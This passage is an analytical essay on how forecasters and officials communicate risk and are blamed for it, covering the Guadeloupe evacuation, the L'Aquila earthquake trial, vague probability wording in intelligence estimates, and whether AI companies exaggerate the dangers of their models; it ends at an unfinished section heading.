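At a 40% chance, the threshold formula favours evacuation if a miss would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Not every magmatic eruption would have reached the towns. If only one in ten had done so, the chance of disaster would have been 4%, and the ratio would have had to exceed 24 to justify evacuation. About 70,000 people lived around the volcano, so officials could reasonably have believed the ratio was higher than that. One weakness of the estimates is that the experts supplied them decades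 later, when they knew the volcano had calmed down.

Beauducel and Besson also point to four other volcanoes, including Mount St Helens and Pinatubo, where magma erupted between 53 and 186 days after the first steam explosion. An official therefore could not safely relax after a few quiet weeks. But all four volcanoes are famous for having erupted, so a fair estimate of how often steam explosions lead to something worse would also include volcanoes that went quiet.

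The Conseil d'État (1983) applied a much simpler test in the decision known as Rodes. A claimant had asked it to annul the prefect's orders, including the evacuation, after a tribunal in Basse-Terre rejected his case in 1980. The Conseil d'État rejected it too. It noted that the July report had been moderately optimistic, but that other specialists had then reached alarming conclusions and announced a major eruption for 15 August. It ruled that the prefect had been entitled to act, given these exceptional circumstances, the urgency and the limited area affected. The court avoided outcome bias because it did not blame him when the predicted eruption never happened.

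Rodes did not settle who should pay for a false alarm. The claimant asked the court to annul the orders, and in deciding his claim it did not rule on whether anyone had been at fault or whether the state owed residents compensation without fault. French courts can in principle award compensation for a lawful measure that places an exceptional burden on a few people, so the evacuation's legality did not by itself rule out such a claim.

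The scientists who had advised evacuation mainly lost the public's respect. According to Beauducel and Besson, residents still considered the evacuation unnecessary three decades later, and the local observatory was still trying to regain their trust. This loss of trust could matter a great deal because the volcano became restless again in 1992.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Franco Barberi, an Italian volcanologist, was a member of the international committee in Guadeloupe. Thirty-two years later he was acting chairman of the Major Risks Commission, which advised Italy's Civil Protection Department on natural hazards, when the commission met to discuss a series of tremors around L'Aquila.

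The tremors had begun in autumn 2008, and there were more than 100 in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur with no standing among seismologists, was alarming people by claiming that radon gas could reveal a coming earthquake. Raising a false alarm is an offence under Italian law, and the police reported Giuliani for it after his warnings caused panic in Sulmona, a town more than 50 km from L'Aquila. Before the disaster, raising a false alarm carried a more obvious legal risk than failing to warn.

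On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national department, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible, and told her that her staff must never write such things. He said that he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila as a "media move", to "reassure and calm people". The experts would tell people that many small tremors released energy and so prevented a large one (trial papers, translated in Imperiale and Vanclay, 2018, *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*).

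The department gave the public a different account of the meeting's purpose. In a press note quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, it promised to give citizens all the available information about the tremors.

The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to grow stronger. Barberi added that L'Aquila lay in an earthquake zone, that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public.

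A person who attended the meeting told Imperiale and Vanclay that the formal minutes were accurate. The minutes are dated the day of the earthquake, which might raise suspicions that someone improved them afterwards, but Stati's thanks already appear in the draft, which is dated four days earlier.

Before the meeting that day, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview. He said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He added that people would do better to drink a glass of the local wine than to worry. Broadcasters showed the interview after the meeting, so viewers could easily take it for the commission's conclusion. Most experts reject the claim about energy, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine.

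At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city.

### What the charge was

The court accepted that no one could have predicted the L'Aquila earthquake, although the trial became famous as a prosecution of scientists for failing to predict it. Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L’Aquila Earthquake Trial*, explains that Judge Marco Billi distinguished predicting an earthquake from assessing the risk of one. He held that the defendants had enough information to assess the risk properly, including the city's seismic history and the weakness of many buildings. Instead, they had let people believe that no strong earthquake was coming, which no one could have predicted either.

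Billi wrote that the defendants' conduct was a careless assessment of the risk, which led to incomplete and misleading information, and that reassurance was the effect of this conduct, Blitz Quotidiano reports. Summaries that describe the offence as false reassurance are therefore closer to the truth but still not quite right.

English accounts can also make the charge sound more sinister than it was. Imperiale and Vanclay translate part of it as "conspiracy", but the judgment (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012) uses the term *cooperazione colposa*, which means joint negligence and does not require a plot.

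Billi nevertheless thought the defendants' guilt was serious. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* quotes his view that they had taken part in Bertolaso's media operation in a "conscious and uncritical" way. He sentenced them to two years more than the prosecutor had requested.

| Court | Six scientists | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years | Guilty, six years |
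| Appeal court, November 2014 | Acquitted | Guilty over 13 deaths and cleared over 16, two years, suspended |
| Supreme Court, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

### Did reassurance cause the deaths?

The prosecution blamed the defendants for 29 of the 309 deaths. It argued that these victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but stayed in bed because of what they had heard from the experts. Two such tremors struck that night, at about 11 p.m. and 1 a.m.

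Italian lawyers call this kind of link, in which one person's words lead another to make a fatal decision, psychic causation. Billi tried to establish it for each victim separately. He asked relatives and friends what the victim had done during earlier tremors, whether the victim had known the outcome of the meeting and whether the victim's habits had then changed. He also relied on anthropological research and common experience.

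This method did rule out some cases. Billi did not hold the defendants responsible if a victim had stayed at home for other reasons, or if the victim's usual precautions would not have helped. One elderly woman was too frail to spend the night outdoors, so her usual precaution was to sleep near the door. Her roof fell too quickly for that to have saved her.

Still, the evidence was weak. Witnesses were recalling private conversations after a terrible loss, when people naturally look for a reason why someone stayed inside. The inquiry also started from people who had died indoors. Many others may have heard the same reassurance and gone outside anyway, or stayed in bed without hearing it. To estimate how much the broadcast changed behaviour, researchers would need to compare people who heard it with people who did not, including survivors. Even then, a court would not know why a particular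 person stayed at home, which a manslaughter conviction requires it to establish.

Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that, at the appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a causal link, that their clients were not responsible for what De Bernardinis said, and that their scientific opinions had been correct. The appeal court acquitted them mainly because it thought informing the public was the department's job. It treated the meeting as private advice to the department, since too few members of the commission had attended for it to count as an official session, and it found no proof that the scientists knew of a plan to make a public statement.

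Parts of this reasoning are hard to reconcile with the evidence. Barberi attended the press conference that followed the meeting. Later that evening, he and another scientist, Mauro Dolce, separately telephoned Bertolaso to say that it had gone "as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that the meeting was a political stunt. But the calls are weaker evidence about the other four scientists, and even Barberi and Dolce could have gone along with a publicity exercise and still given an honest opinion about earthquakes.

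The courts also disagreed about whether the scientists should have discussed how many homes might collapse. Billi faulted them for not doing so, but the higher courts said those present had known about the poor state of the buildings for at least 20 years and did not need to discuss it. That may answer the charge that the department received bad advice, but it is little answer to residents, who were deciding whether to sleep indoors and may not have known what the experts knew.

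De Bernardinis's interview gave the prosecution a more direct link to the deaths, because he had spoken to the public himself and what he said was wrong. The appeal court accepted that his words had contributed to 13 deaths. It therefore still applied psychic causation, but to fewer victims and only one speaker.

In a later civil case over a collapsed apartment building, a court ruled in 2022 that the victims bore 30% of the responsibility because they had been imprudent not to leave after the second tremor. It assigned 40% to the builder's heirs and 15% to each of two ministries (VelvetMag, 2022). The ruling astonished bereaved families. A lawyer whose daughter died in the building objected that the Supreme Court had already upheld the conviction of a member of the commission. Courts might thus find that a resident who trusted an official's assurance was a victim of negligence but also partly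 to blame.

### Should careless reassurance be a crime?

An official who faces no penalty has little reason to avoid giving false comfort. Calm is useful immediately, and usually no disaster follows to expose the mistake. Bertolaso wanted to stop a panic, and nothing except his own scruples discouraged him from promising too much. The threat of prosecution adds a deterrent. A criminal investigation can also uncover facts that an official inquiry might have missed or left unpublished, such as Bertolaso's telephone call. Imperiale and Vanclay therefore object to calling the trial a witch hunt and argue that disaster trials can help institutions learn.

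The opposing argument is that experts will stop speaking frankly. After the appeal, the seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that the possibility of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion". The punishment also depended on luck. If the earthquake had come a month later or been smaller, nobody would have gone to prison for the same meeting and interview. The scientists could hardly have known what the law required of them, since no regulation defined a proper risk assessment.

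The two rulings give scientists different incentives. Under Billi's judgment, experts who correctly called a large earthquake unlikely could still go to prison if a court later found their analysis too superficial. Their safest course would be to warn whenever in doubt or refuse to serve on the commission. Under the final ruling, a scientist who gives sound advice is safe, and so is an official who passes it on accurately. De Bernardinis could have said that a big earthquake was unlikely but possible, as the commission had concluded. The final ruling penalizes saying something false, which gives an honest forecaster no reason to exaggerate.

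Lucy Jones, a seismologist who advised the US Geological Survey on reducing risk, told Physics World that the appeal court's result seemed appropriate, but she did not think it excused the scientists from learning to communicate better. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, called it "simplistic" to place all the responsibility for informing the public on De Bernardinis and his department. The ruling leaves a gap, because experts who gave sound advice can stay silent without legal risk while an official misrepresents them.

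Acquittal also came late, after proceedings that lasted more than five years. Barberi's lawyer told Eos that the case had been very hard on Barberi emotionally and professionally. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016. Experts deciding whether to advise a government may fear an investigation even if they are confident of being acquitted.

### Did warnings increase afterwards?

The clearest reaction to the 2012 verdict came the next day, when the commission's new chairman, the physicist Luciano Maiani, and several other senior figures announced their resignations. Maiani said that scientists could not work calmly under such conditions. This shows that the verdict made people less willing to serve as advisers, although they may have resigned as much in protest as to avoid liability.

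The best-known case of possible over-warning came three months later in Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake had shaken the area on 25 January 2013. On the evening of 31 January, civil protection officials passed on a warning from seismologists that more shocks might follow. Mayors urged people to leave their homes, and thousands spent the night in cars, sports halls or other shelters, but no strong earthquake came.

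Many Italians saw this alert as a consequence of L'Aquila, and the timing makes that plausible. But one false alarm cannot show that officials had lowered their threshold for issuing warnings. Even if the chance of a destructive earthquake that night was only one in 500, a family in a fragile house might well accept a cold night in the car, though not every night for three months. To judge whether the alert was excessive, we would need to know what probability the seismologists had in mind and whether officials would have acted on it before the verdict.

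Italy also changed the law during the trial. The 1992 act under which Billi judged the scientists defined "prediction" as studying the causes of disasters and identifying the risks. In May 2012, five months before the verdict, Italy narrowed the definition to identifying probable scenarios and, "where possible", monitoring events and alerting people. Scotti thinks that a manslaughter conviction would probably have had no basis under the new wording. The change made the advisers' duties clearer without granting them immunity. It cannot have been a response to the convictions, though it may have been a response to the prosecution.

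The convictions gave advisers a reason to warn more, but the clearer law and the eventual acquittals weakened that reason. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare Italian earthquake alerts from before and after 2012 that followed similar tremors, because the total number of alerts also depends on how many tremors there were.

On 29 October 2024 floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The state weather service had issued its highest warning that morning, but the regional government did not send an emergency alert to people's phones until 8:11 p.m., when water had already trapped or killed many of the victims. A judge in Catarroja opened a criminal inquiry into negligent manslaughter. In March 2025 she named as suspects Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her former deputy. The regional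 president, Carlos Mazón, announced his resignation that November, and the inquiry was still open at the end of the year.

As in the final L'Aquila rulings, the judge pursued the people responsible for alerting the public rather than the forecasters. But the suspected failure here was a late warning, whereas De Bernardinis had offered false comfort, so Spanish officials have a more direct reason to send alerts early and often. A rise in phone alerts since the floods would still be hard to interpret, because Spain had introduced the system only about two years before them and authorities were still learning when to use it.

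## Why do intelligence analysts hedge, and does vague wording protect them?

An Italian court could convict Bernardo De Bernardinis because he had plainly claimed that there was no danger, and the claim was false. Intelligence analysts often word their judgements so loosely that no outcome could contradict them. They do this partly from fear of blame, but also because words come more naturally than numbers and a vague phrase lets a divided committee agree. Vague wording does not reliably protect them. Leaders have blamed advisers for vague estimates, and in some experiments forecasters who used numbers kept more credibility than those who used words.

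### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Yugoslavia had broken with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet satellites were arming. The judgement appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal paper that the agencies agree on and send to senior officials.

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds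 they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

No attack came. If each member had written down a number, the most relaxed would have received a Brier penalty of 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the most alarmed 0.64. If war had broken out, the penalties for the most relaxed and the most alarmed would have been reversed. The phrase they signed can't be scored either way. They could have said they had warned of an attack if one came, or that they had only called it possible if none did.

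Calibration can be measured only over many judgements, so one quiet year does not prove the most alarmed member wrong. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, concedes that calibration is difficult to check in national security. It cannot be checked at all when the judgement is worded as "serious possibility", because the phrase states no probability.

The agencies kept the phrase in *NIE-29/1* (1951), a follow-up two months later. They reported no new evidence that Moscow had decided to attack, but thought military preparations gave "added emphasis" to their earlier conclusion. A reader could not tell whether that meant the probability of an attack had risen from 20% to 30% or from 80% to 90%.

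Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned odds to five phrases. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" because they thought that writing about an uncertain world could convey only a general impression. He gave up trying to impose the table.

### Fear of blame and more innocent reasons

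Kent thought self-protection was part of the problem. He wrote that analysts look for an expression that seems to mean something definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". One example is "it appears that", which leaves out to whom it appears and why. Another is a forecast with so many conditions that the reader has to make the estimate. Kent was describing a habit he knew from the inside and included himself in the charge, but he did not measure how often fear caused it.

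He also described pressure to give an estimate. By convention, analysts could not write that something was impossible to estimate. If they tried, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to get the figures from someone who knew less. An analyst with almost no evidence therefore had to give an estimate anyway, and an honest one had to be vague.

Probability words can also imply advice that a number does not. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of an important event deserves attention, but that calling the event "improbable" makes it sound safe to ignore. In an experiment, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numbers did the reverse. Some of the board members who chose "serious possibility" may have meant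 "prepare for this" more than any particular odds.

The best evidence that fear is not the whole explanation is that analysts disagreed about how to describe odds they could plainly see, in tasks where they had nothing to fear. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, showed 26 British analysts eleven circles with different shares painted black and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. They used a wide variety of phrases. In an earlier study that Dhami describes, 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases for a similar task.

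Committees add to the vagueness. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, describe how analysts broaden a judgement until everyone can sign it. They trace this partly to the belief that an estimate must pick one answer, which forces analysts to treat the possibilities as competing. If the estimate listed several outcomes with a probability for each, analysts would have less reason to combine them into one vague judgement.

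Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, are more suspicious. They list three official reasons for avoiding numbers: that figures would suggest too much rigour, that the judgements are uncertain, and that probabilities don't apply to unique events. They dismiss the first two, because a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one in ten or seven in ten, and an analyst who intends such a wide range could state it in numbers. They take the third more seriously, since there is no table of past cases for the fall of the Soviet Union. They answer that a number can express how strongly an analyst believes something, and that a large set of such numbers can be checked even if each event happens only once. They find self-protection the most convincing reason for avoiding numbers, and note that the official list omits it.

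Dhami cites research by Alan Barnes, a former Canadian intelligence manager, who found that Canadian analysts admitted resisting numerical probabilities partly because managers could use them to grade their performance. They also worried that the figures were hard to work out and would look more exact than they were. An analyst can sincerely hold all these worries, so asking analysts for their reasons won't reveal how much each one matters.

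*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals that partly support the poets' worry about false precision. Decision-makers who received numbers were more cautious about risky actions, which suggests that the numbers did not give them false confidence. But participants who had to produce the numbers became more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

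### What the old estimates looked like

Friedman and Zeckhauser read 379 declassified US estimates written between 1964 and 1994. Only 16 (4%) expressed any probability as a number, even counting phrases such as "close to even". Another 70 (18%) discussed several outcomes without conveying how likely any of them was.

Those findings are consistent with analysts avoiding commitment, but more than half of the estimates (200 of 379) discussed a single possibility and did not explain the alternatives. An analyst who mainly wanted to avoid blame would have listed every outcome. Some of these single forecasts were still hard to check because they used vague words such as "significant". Even so, false certainty was at least as common a fault as evasion.

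Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest a reason. Officials often speak of an analyst's "batting average", the share of calls that turn out right. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thought there was a 60% chance that Syria's president would survive the year. If a correct call earned one point and she predicted that he would survive, she could expect 0.6 of a point. If she instead stated 60% and 40%, and her score was the probability she had given to the actual outcome, she could expect only 0.52. Like the forecaster whose penalty was not squared, she does best by overstating what she knows. The hope of credit therefore pushes analysts towards false certainty, even though blame can push them towards vagueness.

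Only one estimate in the collection gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes. This 1990 paper on the crisis in the Soviet Union set out four scenarios for the coming year, each with a rough probability. The collection contains only declassified papers and ends in 1994, so it does not show how analysts write now.

### Does the shield work?

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They replied that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the officer who wrote this meant it as a warning that the odds of success were about three in ten. Supporters of the plan quoted it as an endorsement, and Kennedy came to believe that the Joint Chiefs approved.

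Vague wording did not protect these advisers. After the landing failed, Kennedy complained that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". A written estimate of 30% would have protected them far better because they could have shown it to anyone who accused them of optimism. The phrase they chose could protect them only if people remembered what the advisers had meant by it.

Friedman argues that unfair criticism need not discourage analysts from being clear. According to Heard's (2019) review of Friedman's book *War and Chance*, the chapter on blame finds that analysts have been criticized as often for failing to deal seriously with uncertainty as for being specific. Heard, a CIA officer writing under a pen name, is not fully persuaded. He points out that policymakers remember their own history in ways that favor them. Kennedy, for example, had an obvious interest in remembering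 that nobody had warned him. This makes presidents' complaints weaker evidence.

A history of intelligence failures would also leave out any vague estimate that protected the analysts who wrote it, because that estimate would have caused no scandal. We therefore can't tell from the famous cases how often vague wording protects analysts, only that it can fail to.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change only the wording. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark told participants that an expert had called an outcome unlikely, either in words or with a number such as 20%, and that it had then happened. The expert's credibility suffered least when the forecast was a number. An analyst worried about blame would expect the opposite. One explanation is that "20%" reminds people that the event could happen, while "unlikely" leads them to expect that it won't.

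Collins and Mandel got the same result when they repeated that situation, but they also tested others. When forecasters gave a low probability and the event did not happen, they were more credible if they had used words rather than numbers. Choosing words or numbers made no difference to their credibility when they gave a high probability.

An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. These results suggest that giving a number helps the forecaster that one time and hurts her slightly the other four. She would benefit overall only if her reputation depended much more on the time the event happened than on the times it didn't. That may well be true in intelligence, where people hold inquiries after attacks but not when none occur, but neither experiment measured it.

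The experiments also compared numbers with fairly clear words. "Unlikely" is definite enough that people can hold the forecast against the person who made it. "Serious possibility" commits the forecaster to much less, so a fair test of hedging would include phrases like it. The test would also give the audience some power over the forecaster, since an analyst may care less about a low rating than about losing a promotion.

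### Cautious Canadians

In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published one of the few large tests of real intelligence forecasts. They examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian unit whose analysts had to attach numerical probabilities to their judgements. The analysts gave clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't, and their forecasts were well calibrated.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Tetlock and Mellers note that people who answer difficult questions are normally overconfident, with weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers as rare exceptions.

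Underconfident analysts pull both high and low probabilities towards the middle, as if they feared being confidently wrong in either direction. Fear of misses alone cannot explain this, because it would raise the high probabilities of harm too. Suppose the penalty grows with the cube of the error instead of its square, so that large errors are penalised much more heavily than small ones. An analyst then minimises the expected penalty by reporting the square root of the odds they believe. A belief of 90%, or nine to one, becomes a report of 75%, or three to one, and a belief of 10% becomes 25%.

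Mandel and Barnes found that underconfidence was greater in forecasts that mattered more for policy, where a mistake would presumably draw more criticism. This supports the idea that analysts hedge to avoid blame. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, the range they would have favoured if they wanted to avoid commitment. Underconfidence was also greater for harder questions, and analysts may not have realised how good they were at answering them. Rescaling the forecasts afterwards removed much of the underconfidence, but it would have done so whatever the cause.

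A unit could test whether its analysts are underconfident because they don't know how skilled they are or because they fear blame. For a year, it would give them feedback on their calibration without showing it to their managers. Ignorance would be the more likely cause if the underconfidence disappeared, and fear would be more likely if it persisted until managers promised not to use the scores in appraisals.

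### Blamed for one error, then for the other

In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing to attack Israel across the Suez Canal. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat more seriously, raised the army's readiness and called up some reservists at considerable expense. May passed without an attack, and Zeira seemed to have been right.

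That autumn Egypt and Syria massed their forces again. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, US and Israeli intelligence both saw military activity consistent with an attack but concluded that the Arab armies would not attack. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, wrote two reports in early October arguing that the Egyptian exercise was cover for a real assault, but his superior did not pass them on. The attack came on 6 October. An official inquiry recommended removing both Zeira and Elazar, so Elazar, who had raised the earlier false alarm, lost his post for missing the real attack.

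Zeira's service had considered war unlikely in May too, so the later miss was not a case of analysts becoming less willing to warn after being criticized for a false alarm. They sincerely believed that Egypt would not fight until it had better long-range weapons. The false alarm in May probably strengthened that belief, and its expense gave Elazar and the government a reason not to overrule their intelligence chief again. Historians disagree about whether it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since Egypt may have planned an attack and postponed it.

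In the United States, this swing began with the attacks of 11 September 2001. US intelligence agencies had warned that summer that al-Qaeda wanted to strike, but could not say when or where. They were still blamed for failing to "connect the dots", which is further evidence that vague wording offers little protection after a disaster.

A year later they made the opposite error. In their October 2002 estimate, they wrote that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. Investigators later found no such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes parts of the estimate as "significantly inaccurate". Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that its opening section began with 42 paragraphs supporting the main judgement, while a dissent on the nuclear programme got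 a two-paragraph text box.

Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern *accountability ping-pong*. Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it lowers its threshold for warning. That produces more false alarms. Other critics attack it for those, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Like the tornado forecasters of 2012, the agency changes the mix of its errors without getting better at telling real dangers from false ones.

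They argue that an agency trapped in this game will learn to write estimates that are "as qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable as it can get away with". Their invented example of a typical estimate predicts that North Korea will probably continue its threats, but that a new leader raises the possibility of sharp change towards either confrontation or conciliation. An agency that wrote this could claim foresight after almost any outcome.

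Politicians may prefer vagueness too. If analysts gave them an honest probability, they would have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and few want to admit to accepting any risk of a radiological bomb in an American city. Tetlock and Mellers cite a report that Vice President Dick Cheney considered even a 1% chance of missing Iraqi weapons intolerable. Under the threshold formula, acting at 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers think politicians are entitled to argue for such a ratio in public, but not to press analysts for a higher probability.

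The ping-pong account is an argument about incentives, supported by well-known examples. Tetlock and Mellers draw curves to show how much ping-pong reduces accuracy, but they stress that the curves are speculative. There is also no record of thousands of intelligence warnings, like the one for tornadoes, that could show whether the agencies' threshold for warning shifted after 2001.

The Iraq estimate fits the argument only loosely. An agency with a lower threshold for warning would have said that Iraq might have weapons even though the chance was modest, but in this estimate the analysts wrote that they firmly believed the programmes existed. They believed this partly because they relied on a defector who turned out to be unreliable, and partly because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than the agencies had thought. Blame for missing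 the 2001 attacks may also have made them less inclined to question the evidence, but nobody has shown how much.

### The house in Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects their answers from published accounts. The CIA officer who led the search said 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most said about 80%, and some said as low as 30% or 40%.

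Morell attributed the spread to people's different career experiences. Those hunting al-Qaeda had had a run of successes and trusted their judgement, while those who had worked on Iraq, including Morell, had been badly wrong. He told the president that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in Abbottabad.

Ordinary learning may explain this, although it looks like an effect of blame. An analyst who has seen persuasive circumstantial evidence turn out to be wrong has good reason to trust such evidence less, even if nobody criticised her. The lowest figures are even weaker evidence of blame's influence because, according to Friedman, they came from teams whose job was to argue against the theory. Bin Laden's presence in the house also doesn't prove that 95% was the right estimate.

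Obama reportedly said that the numbers offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even. In a television interview after the raid, he called it a "55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have combined the estimates. If 40% and 80% are equally credible, the sensible figure to act on is 60%. According to Heard, Friedman used the full set of answers to calculate odds of about two in three.

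Heard thinks it is easy for a scholar to correct a president in print. But because the advisers of 2011 gave numbers, the president knew how widely they disagreed. Kent's board had disagreed about as widely in 1951, but the words it used hid this from the people who relied on its estimate.

### Standard terms

After Iraq, American and British agencies adopted official lists of probability terms. The current US rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to choose from a fixed set of phrases, each with a range of percentages. British agencies use a similar list called the probability yardstick. The table compares both with Kent's proposal.

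| Kent, 1964 | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% |
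| | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% |

Under the American rule, Kent's board could not have agreed on a phrase so easily, because its members' odds ran from "unlikely" to "likely". They would have had to argue about the difference or report it. Heard confirms that estimates now routinely include a list of terms at the back, which Kent could not get added.

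The bands are still wide, so an American "unlikely" can mean 21% or 44%. A precaution is justified at 21% if a miss does about four times as much harm as a false alarm, and at 44% if a miss does only slightly more harm. Friedman thinks the lists encourage vagueness and wants analysts to give a single figure, such as 75%. Heard considers this more radical than most supporters of numbers would accept.

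Analysts and readers also interpret the words in their own ways. Dhami found that the British analysts' own vocabulary did not include all the official phrases. In another study she describes, 61 Canadian and British analysts ranked the official terms in roughly the right order but gave them numerical meanings that differed from the official ones.

Readers do little better without help. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the American terms and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Without a guide, their answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%, but it barely helped if people had to click on a table or hover over the word to see the range. A glossary at the back of an estimate probably does little good either, because readers have to look up the range there too.

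The lists make it harder for analysts to hide behind an odd phrase, and they let someone check a long run of forecasts at least roughly. How much that worries analysts depends on whether anyone checks, and Friedman and Zeckhauser found in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies did not do so systematically. The lists also don't stop an analyst from leaving out a probability altogether, by writing that a government "could" attack or that she "cannot rule out" an attack. AI companies sometimes write about the dangers of their own models in the same way.

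## Do AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models or play them down?

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the dangers of their models and to play them down. They talk readily about dangers that make their models look powerful, but have more to lose by admitting that they ran a test carelessly or noticed a breach late. There is little evidence that they claim more danger than they believe exists. In April 2026, an outside test found that a widely mocked warning about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview described a real advance.

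### Danger as an advertisement

Critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating start from the idea that a dangerous product must be a powerful one. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the word *criti-hype* for overblown self-criticism that promotes a technology. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say AI could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

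In a speech reported in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed three motives for AI companies to talk of catastrophe: it brings free publicity, convinces investors that the technology is powerful, and encourages governments to restrict the free models that undercut companies which have spent billions on training. The last motive makes sense if safety rules cost about the same whatever a company's size. Testing and paperwork that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but all the revenue of one earning $50 million. Warnings can also protect a company after a disaster, because its executives can say that they saw it coming.

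One reply is that a company can boast without mentioning danger. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Parmy Olson's Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, suggests why a company might talk about danger anyway. She cites research going back to the 1940s in which arguments became more persuasive when the speaker admitted their weaknesses, especially to educated or sceptical audiences.

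The tactic may also backfire. In March 2026, 57% of respondents to an NBC poll said AI's risks outweighed its potential benefits. Fast Company partly blames the companies' own gloomy messages, but does not separate their effect from that of job losses, cheating and the other things people dislike about AI. The warnings have not won over every politician either. Donald Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

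A motive to exaggerate does not show that anyone has exaggerated. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues' fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. If so, readers have to judge whether warnings are true by what the models can do, not by whether the warnings help to sell AI.

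### Two models held back

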